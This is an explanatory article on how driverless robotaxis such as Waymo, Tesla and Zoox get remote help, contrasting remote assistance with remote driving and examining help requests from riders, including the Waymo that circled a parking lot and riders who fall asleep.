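# Help requests for driverless vehicles raised by riders, first responders and bystanders

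## How driverless vehicles get remote help, and who else can ask for it

A driverless vehicle is a car, truck or delivery robot that uses sensors and software to travel in public with nobody at the controls. The best-known examples are robotaxis, which passengers hail through a phone app. Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs the largest robotaxi service in the United States, and Tesla and Amazon-owned Zoox run smaller ones. These companies employ office staff, sometimes thousands of miles away, to help vehicles that get stuck or meet something unusual. The vehicle itself usually sends the request for help, but a passenger can also press a support button, a police officer can call a company hotline, and a passer-by can try to report a car that is blocking the street.

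Engineers call the hardware and software that drive the vehicle an automated driving system, or ADS. SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) applies its autonomous-vehicle rules to Levels 3, 4 and 5. A robotaxi with an empty driver's seat is Level 4, which means the ADS does all of the driving, but only within limits set by the company. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), filed with the commission that regulates paid passenger services in California, lists the limits for that state. The vehicles can drive on freeways and city streets at any hour, including in rain and fog, but not on roads with widespread snow or ice. When a vehicle meets conditions outside its limits, the ADS should bring it to a "minimal risk condition", which usually means pulling over and stopping.

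### Advice and remote driving

In remote assistance, a person elsewhere sends advice to the automated driving system (ADS), which keeps control of the driving. In remote driving, that person steers, brakes and accelerates over a wireless link. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium published an industry definition of remote assistance in 2023, after the self-driving truck company Aurora had pressed for one. Under that definition, according to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), a remote assistant may give information or advice but may not do any of the real-time driving. The ADS alone works out how to carry out a suggestion safely.

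Delay is one practical reason for the distinction between remote driving and remote advice. Someone who steers from a distance has to see the road as it is now, and *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites research suggesting that a lag of only 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. Waymo argues that such delays matter far less when the ADS is driving and can check old advice against the current scene.

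Two companies, Tesla and Waymo, have a backup option close to remote driving. Tesla's operators can take direct control as a last resort, starting at 2 miles per hour or less and never going above 10. Specially trained Waymo agents can use a tool to prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road and onto the shoulder, at 2 miles per hour and at fixed steering angles. Waymo said in February 2026 that nobody had yet used the tool outside training.

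Philip Koopman, an engineer who works on the safety of autonomous vehicles, disputes the companies' distinction between assisting and driving. Waymo had described a remote assistant's contribution as "just one additional input" to the software. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman replies that the accelerator pedal in a modern car is also just one input to a computer, and that supplying one input can be enough to make someone a driver. Whether "driver" is the right word is partly a legal question, but a remote assistant's advice can determine what a car does even when the ADS is able to reject it. According to Markey's office, the National Transportation Safety Board found that a Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant.

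### One request, from the car to an agent and back

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) compares an ordinary request to phoning a friend. If something blocks the lane ahead and the ADS cannot settle on a way round, it sends a request, which Waymo's system matches with a free agent certified for that kind of question. The simplest questions are whether the cabin is clean or occupied. While it waits, the ADS keeps driving or holds its position, and continues to look for its own answer. Waymo says that the ADS resolves the vast majority of requests before any agent replies.

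If the agent replies first, they might suggest a path around the obstacle. The ADS checks that path against current sensor data. Waymo's letter to Senator Edward Markey points to a video in which the car held off from taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. Once the road had cleared, the car backed up to make space, the agent proposed merging back into the road, and the car did so. Agents reply to requests in "a matter of seconds" on average. The agent then returns to a pool and waits for the next request, which may come from any car in the fleet.

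The process varies by company. Motional's vehicle stops and sends a proposed plan with its request for help, so the remote agent often only has to approve it. In a crowded pickup area, the agent might instead suggest two consecutive lane changes to get past the blockage. If the vehicle and the agent cannot solve the problem remotely, the vehicle stays where it is and Motional may send someone to it.

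Some requests keep the car waiting until a person answers. Waymo's cars treat a traffic signal with no power as a four-way stop, but in some cases the ADS first sends a request for an agent to confirm that it is safe and appropriate to go. Waymo (2026) explained in a January filing with the California commission that the car then waits until an agent has dealt with the request. The ADS is still in control in the sense that nobody else is steering, but a slow reply leaves the car standing at a junction.

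### What the companies told Senator Markey

Much of the public detail on remote help for driverless vehicles comes from an inquiry by Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts. On 3 February 2026 he sent Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox 14 questions about their remote staff. All seven had replied by late March. None would say how often its staff help, but most explained fairly clearly how help starts.

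Waymo gave the plainest answer, saying that its agents provide advice "only when requested by the ADS" and do not passively watch a vehicle or group of vehicles for signs of trouble. The company calls this event-driven assistance, meaning that remote staff look at a vehicle only after a request arrives. Ryan McNamara, the former Navy pilot who runs Waymo's operations and signed its letter, rejected Markey's comparison with aircraft dispatchers because a dispatcher follows a flight for its whole journey.

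Tesla told Markey that it uses remote assistance when the ADS or a rider requests help. Its operators watch a queue of requests and connect to a car only when internal software assigns it to them. When the request comes from a rider, the operator can talk with them over two-way audio. When the request comes from the ADS, the operator can advise the vehicle or change its path. Tesla's letter also lists commands such as a short nudge forwards or backwards, unlocking the doors, a system reboot and a change of destination, but it does not clearly tie them to one kind of request.

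Zoox's remote staff, whom it calls TeleGuidance tacticians, monitor the robotaxis in its fleet but are not "in the loop" until the ADS requests help. Zoox did not explain what a tactician may do on noticing something odd that the ADS has not raised. Aurora, Motional and Nuro described help that begins when the vehicle meets an uncertain situation. May Mobility wrote that its agents suggest driving choices or approve ones that the vehicle proposes. It also mentioned sessions that its team "initiates", which may or may not mean that staff can start one unprompted.

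The companies gave these accounts themselves, to a critic who suspected that their vehicles rely heavily on people, so they had some reason to stress that nobody is watching the vehicles. Only Waymo cited an outside check on its remote assistance, a 2025 audit by the certification firm TÜV SÜD, which found that Waymo's practices followed the consortium's 2023 guidance.

Waymo said that, as of 17 February 2026, it had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of about 3,000 vehicles, or some 43 vehicles per agent. Roughly half of the agents worked in Arizona and Michigan and the other half in two cities in the Philippines. On Waymo's account, no agent has 43 cars to look after, although Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* described the agents as "overseeing" the fleet. The pool works more like a call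 centre, where the workload depends on how many requests come in at once.

The fleet has since grown to 4,000 vehicles as of October, with 20,000 planned by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). The reported target for the end of 2026 is 8,000 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). The February number seems to be the latest public count of agents. At the February ratio of agents to vehicles, a fleet of 20,000 would need about 470 agents on duty. Waymo probably expects to need fewer, since it says improvements to the ADS have reduced requests per mile and it will adjust staffing to match.

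### Faults that produce no request

Event-driven assistance suits a vehicle whose software has detected a problem. The ADS sends a request, and companies design their vehicles to reach a safe stop on their own if nobody answers. Aurora, for instance, requires that a truck stay safe even when no specialist responds, by pulling off the freeway if necessary. But the ADS has to initiate both the request and the safe stop. When it treats a mistake as normal driving, as with a Waymo car that circled a parking lot, it sends no request and nothing triggers a safe stop. Remote agents then have no reason to look at the car's cameras, and they find out about the fault only if the company's fleet monitoring detects it or a person notices and gets in touch.

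In fleet monitoring, software or staff flag odd behaviour in the data a vehicle sends, separately from any request by the ADS. Waymo has described several parts of its monitoring. Support staff contact passengers if the car's diagnostics show that they have not buckled their seat belts. Onboard software alerts operational teams immediately if it detects a possible collision or an interrupted trip, and interference with the external sensors also triggers an alert. After a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo added an internal alarm for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic signals.

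All of these work only for problems that the company anticipated and that leave a clear trace in the data. A car that drives smoothly round the same loop, or stops lawfully in a spot that a fire crew needs, may leave no such trace. Waymo may well have broader monitoring that it has not described, but on the public record, the ADS does not detect everything that a person nearby would call a problem.

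### Who answers when a person asks

Waymo's passenger safety plan, part of its January 2026 filing, sends different people to different staff.

Waymo riders can reach a team called Rider Support through the in-car screen or the phone app, and Waymo says its agents typically answer calls and chats within 60 seconds. Rider Support is separate from remote assistance. Its agents see live information about the trip and can pass a problem on to more senior staff. At Tesla, a rider's request goes directly to the remote assistance operators, whose job includes giving the car instructions.

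First responders, meaning police, fire and ambulance crews and the 911 dispatchers who send them, deal with Waymo's Event Response Team. The team is made up of the company's most experienced remote staff, all in the United States, who also handle collisions and arrange towing. First responders can scan a QR code on the car's window to reach a dedicated hotline, and the team can speak to an officer through the car's speakers. The team can also authorise an officer to switch the car to manual mode and drive it. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that when a Waymo blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, a police officer got into the car and drove it out of the way. In other cases, Waymo sends its own roadside staff or a tow truck.

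Bystanders are everyone else nearby, such as pedestrians, neighbours and drivers stuck behind the vehicle. The plan offers them a contact form on Waymo's website. A community support team reviews each submission and passes it to Rider Support for a first reply within 24 hours. That is soon enough for a complaint about past driving but too slow when a car is blocking the road.

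## What counts as a request raised by a person: the car that circled a parking lot

A human-raised request is a live request for help that a person in or near the vehicle begins, where "live" means that the problem is still going on when the message arrives. A rider who presses the support button during a trip has made such a request, but a neighbour who fills in Waymo's contact form that evening has not, because it is too late to change what the car does. A 911 dispatcher's call to the company on behalf of an officer at the scene also counts, because the dispatcher is passing on the officer's request.

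To classify an event, it helps to ask who or what noticed the problem first, who made contact first, and who could act. People often treat these as one question because in an ordinary taxi the driver does all three.

### Noticing, making contact and acting

Whether a request counts as human-raised depends on who makes contact first. A request sent by the ADS is an ADS request, even if the passenger has been objecting to the route for several minutes. If fleet monitoring prompts staff to call the rider, the company has made contact first, so that call is not human-raised either. If a person gets in touch after the trip, that is a complaint, which may lead to a refund or a software fix but cannot help with that trip.

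In December 2024, according to Hill (2024), a passer-by filmed an empty Waymo circling a roundabout, for 37 laps by some reports. Noticing and filming the fault did not amount to a request, because a video on social media does not reach the staff who could deal with it. There was a human-raised request only if somebody also contacted Waymo.

Fortune (2023) published a clearer example, a passenger's account of a San Francisco ride in a robotaxi called Peaches, run by Cruise, then General Motors' self-driving company. The dashboard screen showed that the destination was now about 20 minutes away. The passenger asked the car what was going on, got no answer, and used a feature that connects riders with a call centre. The representative confirmed that the car was confused and assured the passenger that it now had the right destination. The car headed the right way for a while, then went wrong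 again, and the passenger contacted the call centre a second time. Both times, the passenger noticed the problem and initiated the contact, but Cruise had the power to redirect the car.

One ride can therefore produce several requests, as well as questions that never reach the company. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Self-Driving Taxi Goes Rogue, Blocking Traffic & Evading Capture* (2021) describes a Waymo that blocked a lane beside roadworks while its passenger, JJ, waited for the company's roadside crew. Construction workers asked JJ whether someone could move the car, which was not a request to the company because it went only to the passenger. The car then drove off before the crew reached it and got stuck again, and JJ had to make another call.

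Software can also prompt a person to ask for help. Under its January 2026 safety plan, Waymo may show riders a message on the in-car screen inviting them to report an urgent need for support. If a rider accepts, the request counts as raised by a person, even if the software detected the trouble first, because the rider opened the contact.

### Eight loops in Scottsdale

On Monday 9 December 2024, Mike Johns, a technology entrepreneur from the Los Angeles area, took a Waymo to Phoenix's Sky Harbor airport to fly home. The car began circling a parking lot instead of leaving it. NBC DFW places the lot in Scottsdale, Arizona, and Lake's *A Waymo passenger filmed his self-driving cab losing control* adds that it belonged to the car-hire firm Hertz, but Fox 11 Los Angeles' *Waymo passenger almost misses flight after car drives in circles* places it at the airport.

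Johns told CNN reporter Bacon, in *Waymo passenger nearly misses his flight after car drives in circles*, that by the second loop he felt somebody was pranking him, and by the fourth he was getting dizzy. He counted eight loops. He told ABC13, in *Man's ride to airport takes turn after Waymo gets stuck* (2025), that he wondered whether he would have to jump into the driver's seat if the car reached a tenth.

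While the car was still circling, a support agent began speaking to Johns through its speakers. Her first words in the recording, as transcribed by Fox 11 Los Angeles, were "I received notification that your car might be experiencing some routing issue." He told her that he had a flight to catch and could not get out, and asked whether someone had hacked the car.

The agent asked Johns to open the Waymo app. According to the car website The Autopian, she was directing him to its "My Trip" section when he cut her off and asked her to stop the car herself. Johns later told Lake that he lost patience at this point because the problem was between Waymo and its car and had nothing to do with his phone. The agent told him she had no option to control the car, but she was trying to get it to pull over. Two screens in the cabin showed that the car was pausing the ride and looking for a spot, and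 it then stopped.

Waymo said the car then took Johns to his destination and that the episode delayed him by just over five minutes. Johns estimated five to seven. He caught his flight, and later corrected his first LinkedIn post, which said he had missed it. Waymo did not charge him. The company told Blalock (2025), in *Waymo Stuck Driving in Circles, Sparks Safety Concerns*, that a regularly scheduled software update had since dealt with the fault. It did not publicly explain the fault, and Gizmodo's *LA Man Says He Almost Missed His Flight* noted in January that the cause was still unclear.

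Johns complained on LinkedIn afterwards, and his video had drawn more than two million views and interactions by the time Perez and Fioresi interviewed him for the CBS report *Man nearly misses flight as self-driving Waymo taxi drives around parking lot*. He told them that nobody from Waymo had contacted him, while the company told other reporters that it had left him a voicemail.

### Who raised the alarm

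Many people mistakenly believe that the trapped passenger called for help. The Los Angeles Times' *Los Angeles man is trapped in circling Waymo on way to airport* (2025) describes the video as a recording of Johns's call to customer service to report that the car kept turning in circles. The mistake is easy to make because the clip shows a worried man explaining his problem to a support agent, and it sounds like most calls for help.

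Johns, however, told Bacon that he had not contacted customer support, and that Waymo had recognised the problem and reached him through the car. Lake, who also interviewed him, wrote that the agent started speaking "all of a sudden" after the company had learned of the issue. These two accounts deserve more weight than the Los Angeles Times version, which drew on the video, Johns's posts and an email from Waymo. Johns was angry with the company and had no obvious reason to credit it with spotting the fault. The agent's first sentence also fits his account much better than it fits a call that he had started.

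The most famous call for help from a driverless car probably doesn't count as a request raised by a person, because the available evidence indicates that Johns complained only after Waymo had started the call.

Waymo told reporters about the delay, the fare, the software update and the support team's part in stopping the car, but did not say what had alerted it. There are at least four possibilities.

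The ADS may have asked for help. Fox 11 Los Angeles wrote that the car "can be heard connecting to Waymo support", which might describe a request from the vehicle or just the sound of a line opening. The car kept moving, but that does not rule out a request, because a Waymo can keep driving while it waits for an answer.

The most likely explanation seems to be that fleet monitoring flagged the loops. Waymo (2024) had described alerts for diagnostic problems and interrupted trips in a California safety plan eleven months before the ride. The agent's vague wording ("might be", "routing issue") also sounds like someone reading a category off a screen. But the plan did not cover Arizona, and its example of a diagnostic alert was an unbuckled seat belt, which is much simpler to detect than a car driving competently in the wrong place.

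A Waymo employee may have spotted the car. It is less likely that a remote assistance agent did, since Waymo says those agents do not continuously monitor vehicles. Or someone else in the parking lot may have reported it, in which case a person other than Johns raised the request. None of the published accounts mentions such a person.

It is also unclear whether Johns or Waymo's systems noticed the problem first. If the eight loops took up the whole of a five-minute delay, each lasted a little under 40 seconds, and Johns was suspicious within about 75 seconds. An automatic alert could have come before or after that. Waymo could probably answer both questions from its files. According to Waymo, every contact with Rider Support creates a case record, which staff categorise by type of issue. Its examples of these categories, such as account problems and questions about promotions, do not show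 whether staff also record who started the conversation.

How Waymo learned that Johns's car was circling matters for judging how much these vehicles depend on passengers. If monitoring software detected the loops, then Waymo had some ability to identify a car that was driving smoothly but getting nowhere, and the ride is a poor example of a fault only a human could see. If the ADS requested help, the car had detected that something was wrong but still could not stop circling. If a bystander called, Waymo needed a person to report the problem. News reports have used the ride as evidence of unreliable software, which it is, but it does not show that Waymo would have missed the problem without a passenger.

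### Who could stop the car

The ride gives firmer evidence of a delay between noticing a fault and being able to stop the car. Johns knew within a few loops that the car was malfunctioning, and the agent knew by the time she spoke to him, but the car kept circling during at least part of their conversation.

The agent said that she could not control the car and that she was trying to pull it over, and these remarks were probably consistent. She could not steer or brake, but she apparently could send an instruction to end or pause the trip. The ADS, which was also responsible for the loops, then had to find a place to pull over and do so. Neither she nor Johns could correct the route while the car was moving, and the fault was not fixed until the software update.

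Reports disagree about how well this worked. The Los Angeles Times wrote that the agent seemed to struggle to stop the car, and Perez and Fioresi wrote that she "finally" got it under control after a few minutes. The Autopian objected that in the video the car stops only seconds after Johns asks her to stop it, and questioned whether he had ever been trapped. Both descriptions can be fair, because her instruction may have worked almost as soon as she sent it, but Johns had already been circling for minutes, and she used part of the conversation to try to get him to use his phone.

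ABC13 instead credited Johns, reporting that he "figured out a fix" without describing it. This account is the weakest because it conflicts with the recording and with Waymo's statement that its support team stopped the circling. ABC13 also got the date wrong, placing the ride on the previous Monday when it happened in December.

Johns may have been able to stop the car. Waymo had told California regulators that a pull-over button appeared both in the app and on the in-car screen, and The Autopian suspected that the agent was about to point him to it. "I can't get out of the car" described his experience, but it may not have been literally true. This partly defends Waymo, but a passenger who is dizzy, late and wondering about hackers is not well placed to search an app, and a button is little help if he doesn't know about it or think of it. The agent's instructions could have helped him find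 it, but Johns heard them as an attempt to make him solve the company's problem.

### Three invented cases

The three questions are easier to apply when the facts are complete, as in the following hypothetical cases. In the first, a rider sees the car turn left where the map shows a right, and presses the support button. In the second, a delivery van blocks a narrow street, the car asks for help, and a cyclist stuck behind it phones the company at about the same time. In the third, a rider emails the day after a trip to say the car let her out on the wrong side of a busy road.

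| Case | Who noticed first | Who opened the contact | Who could act | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong turn | The rider | The rider, during the trip | The support agent, within the limits of the agent's tools; the rider, by ending the trip | Human-raised request |
| Blocked street | Unclear without exact times | The ADS and the cyclist, separately | The remote assistance agent who receives the car's request | One ADS request and one human-raised request |
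| Next-day email | The rider | The rider, after the trip | Nobody, as far as that trip is concerned | Complaint |

The report of the wrong turn still counts as a request raised by a person even if the agent finds that the car was avoiding a closed road, because the definition depends on who asked for help.

In the blocked-street example, the cyclist's call counts as a request raised by a person even if the car asked for help ten seconds earlier. The company may learn nothing new from the call, or it may learn that the van's driver has just walked off with the keys. The person who takes the call may be unable to advise the car and would then have to find a colleague who can. Anyone counting these events must also decide whether to count a blockage once or twice when both the car and a person report it.

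The rider's emailed complaint doesn't count as a human-raised request because she sent it after she got out. If she had pressed the support button and said the same thing while still in the car, it would have counted, and an agent might have been able to have the car drop her somewhere safer.

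## Riders asking for help from inside the vehicle

A rider who needs help in a driverless car can call a support agent, request a stop, or open the door. Waymo, Tesla and Zoox all offer some version of these three options, but they differ in who answers the call and what that person can do. Small differences in labels and layout can matter a lot, because a frightened rider will not read a manual.

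### Calling for help

A Waymo rider can tap Support on the in-car screen or call from the Help tab in the phone app. Riders can also use chat for simple questions and email for matters that can wait a day, according to Waymo's *Contact Support*. Support is available in English 24 hours a day. If the buttons fail, Waymo advises riders to keep their phones nearby so that staff can call them, which only works if Waymo already knows that something is wrong.

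The agent who answers works in Rider Support, which is separate from remote assistance. Waymo has published little about what this agent can order the car to do. The agent who spoke to the passenger in the circling car could apparently end or pause the trip. The Daily Dot reported on another rider's recording, in which an agent said "there's no way for us to just physically move the cars." That fits Waymo's position that only the ADS drives. In more serious cases, the Event Response Team may also speak to the rider.

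Tesla's Cybercab is a two-seat robotaxi with no steering wheel or pedals. To get help, riders can touch Support on its screen, use the app or phone the company. Tesla wrote to Senator Markey that riders reach the same operators who send the car commands, but Tesla's *Get Support With Robotaxi* calls the people who answer a "Customer Support team". They may be the same staff. If they are a separate team that has to pass vehicle problems on, Tesla's arrangement is closer to Waymo's than its letter suggests.

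Zoox gives riders the most ways to ask for help. According to Zoox's *Rider Manual* (2025), each seat has a touchscreen with a Help button, and an illuminated Emergency Call Button sits above each row. Riders can also phone or text, and those in Las Vegas and San Francisco can use the app. All of these reach Zoox Support, whose agents can ask the car to pull over, help open the doors and contact emergency services. TeleGuidance tacticians have the separate job of advising the ADS. Zoox's letter to Senator Markey says they cannot see riders' personal information.

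Not every emergency button calls the emergency services. According to a 2024 Waymo help page, the button in Waymo's app calls 911 and sends an urgent notification to Support, whose agents may then speak into the car. Zoox's Emergency Call Button reaches only Zoox Support. A passenger with chest pains who pressed it would have to explain the problem to a company agent, who could then stop the car and call an ambulance. The agent probably knows the car's location better than the passenger does, but the extra conversation takes time. Zoox tells riders to dial 911 themselves if a life is in danger, and Tesla tells them to do so before contacting its support staff.

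### Stopping the car and getting out

The table below compares the ways to end a ride early. It draws on the Zoox manual, Waymo's *In-car features*, Tesla's *Cybercab Rider Guide* (2026) and a Waymo spokesperson's statement to The Daily Dot about door handles.

| | Waymo | Tesla Cybercab | Zoox |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to request a stop | "Pull over" in the app or on the in-car screen | "Pull Over" on the screen or in the app, or a physical STOP button between the ceiling lights | "Pull Over" on the touchscreen, or a request to Support |
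| What staff do | Support may call in to check on the rider | Support may call in; the STOP button also connects the rider to Support | Support speaks to the rider to confirm the request, and then the car pulls over |
| How to open the door | Pull the handle twice | Use the screen or lift the lever lightly; a full pull triggers a mechanical release | Use the touchscreen once the car has parked safely; Support helps after a pull-over; an emergency handle by the window is the last resort |

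Each of these stop buttons sends a request to the ADS, which then looks for a safe place to stop rather than braking immediately. This may take a while on a highway. In April 2026, a Tesla rider in Dallas posted videos of a robotaxi that missed its exit, continued on the highway and then tried to pull over beside fast traffic. Miami Herald's *Tesla Robotaxi Tells Passenger to Exit Car at 40 MPH* reports that a support agent came on the line, but the connection broke seconds later. It is unclear whether the rider or the car started the pull-over. Either way, the rider was relying on the ADS to choose a safe place to stop just after it had missed an exit.

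Zoox confirms a Pull Over request with the rider before stopping, which can prevent an unwanted stop if a child or a dropped bag presses the button, but the conversation may delay a stop the rider needs. Zoox warns that calls from the touchscreen or the Emergency Call Button may take a moment to connect, and it does not say what happens if a rider presses Pull Over and then cannot answer.

Waymo riders can have the car pull over without such a conversation, but the option appears under the cabin preferences, along with temperature and legroom, where a passenger in a hurry could easily miss it. Tesla's physical STOP button is easier to find and does not require a phone or a menu.

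Tesla is also the only one of the three to describe using the door to stop a moving car. If a rider pulls the Cybercab's lever firmly all the way up, the car ends the trip and stops in its lane as soon as it safely can, though at highway speed it may pull over instead. Tesla intends this for imminent danger, or for a car that keeps going after a pull-over request. Elsewhere in the same guide, however, Tesla says the mechanical release is only for a car that has lost power. A rider who read only that page might not think to use it in a moving car. Stopping in the lane is also risky, because it leaves the car in traffic with a door that may be open.

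The Daily Dot's story shows that an exit is little help to riders who do not know about it. The passengers said that Waymo let them out only after they threatened to broadcast live on social media. Waymo replied that they had pressed a button that made the car pull over beside a pavement on a 30 mph road, that they could have left at any time, and that its staff never unlocked the car remotely. Both sides may have been sincere, because the first pull on the handle unlocks the door and the second opens it, so someone who pulls only once could reasonably conclude that the door is locked.

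Companies also tell riders what to do if the car stops unexpectedly. In 2024, Waymo advised riders to stay buckled in and contact Support. On an undated help page, Waymo says that it monitors all its active cars and that its roadside crew will reach a stranded rider "within a few minutes" and drive them to their destination. Tesla also tells riders to stay inside and press Support. Zoox gives conflicting instructions in its manual. On one page it asks riders to contact Support immediately if the robotaxi stops unexpectedly, but on the next it tells them to wait until the car moves or Support contacts them.

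### What the law requires

Much of this is company policy, though the law sets some minimum requirements. Under rules that California's DMV introduced in 2018, a company testing cars without a driver had to maintain a communication link with each one. The link had to let passengers and a remote operator talk to each other if the car had a failure that endangered people or kept it from working as intended. Because the duty depended on a failure in the car, it did not clearly cover a rider who fell ill or was threatened by someone outside while the car was working properly. The rules also set no time limit for answering.

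The European Union's Regulation 2022/1426, which sets technical conditions for approving fully automated vehicles, requires that passengers be able to request a stop. If the vehicle's safety design relies on a remote operator, passengers must also be able to call that operator from inside. Waymo, Tesla and Zoox offer American riders both features, but the EU makes them a condition of approval.

Rules about remote staff may also not cover the people riders speak to. Zoox told Markey that it trains its tacticians to meet section 227.38(f) of the DMV's regulations. But riders speak to Zoox Support, and Zoox's letter does not describe how the company trains those agents.

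### What staff can see and hear

Waymo records video inside the car during trips but records sound only during a voice call with Rider Support or if the rider turns on the microphones, according to a Waymo privacy policy. Waymo's *Fully autonomous FAQs* says staff may use the cameras to help in an emergency, look for lost property or check that riders are following the rules.

Tesla's representatives may look through the Cybercab's cabin camera while they talk to a rider. The screen shows a green symbol when the camera is active and an orange one when the microphone is active. Tesla also uses sound detection. If the car detects a safety event or the rider asks for support, an operator may review a short recording from around that moment.

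Zoox has the broadest access. Its camera records at all times, and Zoox Support monitors riders' behaviour, needs and safety through live audio and video "as needed". The company does not explain when live monitoring is needed.

Under these policies, a rider who shouts for help but cannot reach a button may not be heard. A Zoox agent might hear the shout if one were monitoring that car, and Tesla's sound detection might pick it up. Waymo's microphones would probably be off, so staff would have to notice the problem from video or other data.

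More monitoring reduces riders' privacy. A camera that lets an agent check on a sick passenger also creates a record that police can request. Motor1's *Woman Gets In A Waymo—Then The Car Starts Interrogating Her* reports that Waymo had received at least nine search warrants for vehicle footage from police in San Francisco and Arizona. The number may be higher, since such requests often come with orders not to disclose them.

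### Faults that riders notice and faults that they miss

Riders are well placed to notice a wrong route, because they know where they want to go and can follow the trip on a screen. The passenger in the Cruise car called Peaches caught two wrong turns this way, and the Dallas rider saw the car miss its exit. Riders can also recognise some dangerous driving. In Austin, a Waymo rider named Crawford phoned support during the ride to report that the car was on the wrong side of the road. Motor1 quotes a viewer of Crawford's video who complained that the agent showed "no sense of care or urgency", though one commenter's impression is weak evidence about how Waymo handles calls.

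A rider can be wrong about the route, because a detour around a closed street looks much like a navigation error from the back seat. An agent who can see the live trip data may be able to tell them apart.

Riders also quickly notice threats from outside the vehicle. The ADS can detect a person standing in front of the car, but a passenger is much more likely to understand that the person is trying to frighten them. Responding to the threat is harder. In Jalopnik's *Passengers Threatened And Harassed In Driverless Taxis Feel 'Powerless' To Protect Themselves*, Waymo lists the rider's options as calling 911 through the app, speaking to Rider Support, changing the destination and asking the car to pull over. Jalopnik points out that nearly all of these are indirect. A taxi driver might back up or take another street at once, whereas Waymo warned in 2024 that its car may remain stationary until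 the police arrive. Staff may be able to talk to the people outside through an external speaker, which could help or make matters worse.

Riders also report problems in the cabin, and Waymo gives them a financial reason to do so. It charges riders a $50 cleaning fee if they report their own mess and $100 if the next passenger finds it first. Sarah Vasile, a frequent rider in Los Angeles, pressed the call button to report dog mess on her shoe. Staff thanked her, said the car would return to its depot after the trip, and did not charge her. Without her call, fleet monitoring might have missed the problem until another passenger complained.

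Riders are probably much worse at noticing faults that mainly affect other people than faults that affect themselves. A rider in a stopped robotaxi may notice only the delay and not realize that the car is blocking an ambulance. Riders also can't tell that a sensor is giving bad data if the car is still driving normally. Those who are reading or looking at a phone can easily overlook near misses.

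Zoox asks riders to "be observant throughout your trip" and to report any unexpected behaviour, close call or contact with an object. Its seating makes this harder because the two rows face each other, so one row always travels backwards and has a poor view of the road ahead. Tesla does not ask riders to keep watch in its Cybercab guide, and it offers them games, music and podcasts.

The published cases may overstate how well riders notice faults. Most became news because a passenger realised something was wrong and started filming. Riders who missed a fault had nothing to post, so these cases cannot show how many faults passengers miss.

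### Riders who cannot ask

All of these buttons require the rider to be awake and able to use them. Ditto Kasendar fell asleep in a Waymo on his way home in Los Angeles and woke when firefighters opened the door and asked if he was all right. Bloomberg's *Robotaxi Riders Are Falling Asleep, Sparking Frantic 911 Calls* (Carlson and Lung, 2026) uses his ride to introduce a wider problem that Austin's police and firefighters call "sleepers".

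In Kasendar's case, Waymo's staff called 911 after a remote assistant had tried repeatedly to wake him through the car's speakers and then asked for emergency help. Carlson and Lung describe this as a common procedure, in which staff talk to the rider, check the interior cameras and, if they get no response, often have to call 911 under company rules. The company notices the problem itself and then needs somebody at the scene to deal with it, so such a call is not a human-raised request.

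Austin recorded 99 of these calls in Waymo's first nine months there, or about 11 a month, according to Roger Patterson, a commander with the local ambulance service. *Robotaxi passengers are falling asleep, prompting 911 calls*, the full story in Transport Topics, adds that San Francisco had 250 such incidents in 2025. Austin officials gave that figure at a public meeting, while San Francisco officials did not disclose theirs despite repeated requests. The companies do not publish counts, and Bloomberg's story does not report how many of the 99 calls came from company staff or how many, if any, came from passers-by.

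The story does not include a count of false alarms either. Patterson said that about 3% of the calls, or about three of 99, ended with a trip to hospital. It would be wrong to call the other 96 false alarms, because those riders had failed to respond, even though most did not need further treatment, and a remote agent often could not tell sleep from illness. If the agent cannot say whether the passenger is breathing, Austin's dispatchers treat the call as a possible heart attack and send a crew. This is wasteful because the passenger is usually asleep, but it is hard to fault given the information the dispatchers have.

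The timing of Kasendar's rescue is more worrying than the call. His trip was supposed to take six minutes, and it had ended nearly an hour before the firefighters woke him. It is unclear from the story when the assistant first tried to wake him or when the 911 call was made. If most of that hour passed before the call, the procedure would have been far too slow for a passenger in cardiac arrest. Kasendar was happy with the response and said it made him more likely to use Waymo.

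Digital Trends' *Robotaxis have a passenger problem that no one thought of* reports that San Francisco officials complained to California's regulator about three incidents within a couple of months in which Cruise staff called 911 because a rider did not answer. Cruise could talk to a passenger remotely but could not physically rouse them, and the same is true of Waymo today.

Many riders who fall asleep are probably intoxicated, though the published figures do not separate them from those who are only tired. A drunk rider who is awake may be able to press a button but unable to describe the problem or follow instructions, such as how to leave the car safely.

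Sudden illness is harder to handle because the rider may be conscious but too distressed to call. In December 2025 a woman on her way to hospital in San Francisco gave birth in the back of a Waymo. The vehicle detected "unusual activity", and a remote assistant called in to check on her and then contacted 911. As far as the published account shows, she had not requested help. Tesla's cars similarly open an audio connection with support staff when they detect a crash, and the staff call 911 if nobody responds.

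Disabled riders often need a way to ask for help that suits how they communicate. Waymo's app works with the screen readers that blind people use on their phones. For deaf riders, Waymo's *Accessibility features* explains that the in-car screens display spoken trip updates as text and show a message if Support needs to call. The message does not make the call itself any easier for a deaf rider, so text support matters more. People who need a wheelchair-accessible vehicle get a human driver, because Waymo does not run those vehicles autonomously. They can ask the driver for help, but they do not get the driverless service that Waymo offers other riders.

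Companies deal with young riders partly by restricting who can travel. Tesla bars children under 13 from the Cybercab. Waymo offers teen accounts and may contact a parent after an incident, according to its *What to do after a collision*. Staff may also step in when young passengers have not asked for help. *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns* (Neuman, July 2026) reported that Waymo had disabled a car carrying two 15-year-olds and alerted the police. The pair had allegedly been drinking alcohol and firing toy guns from the vehicle.

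## Police, fire and ambulance crews calling the company

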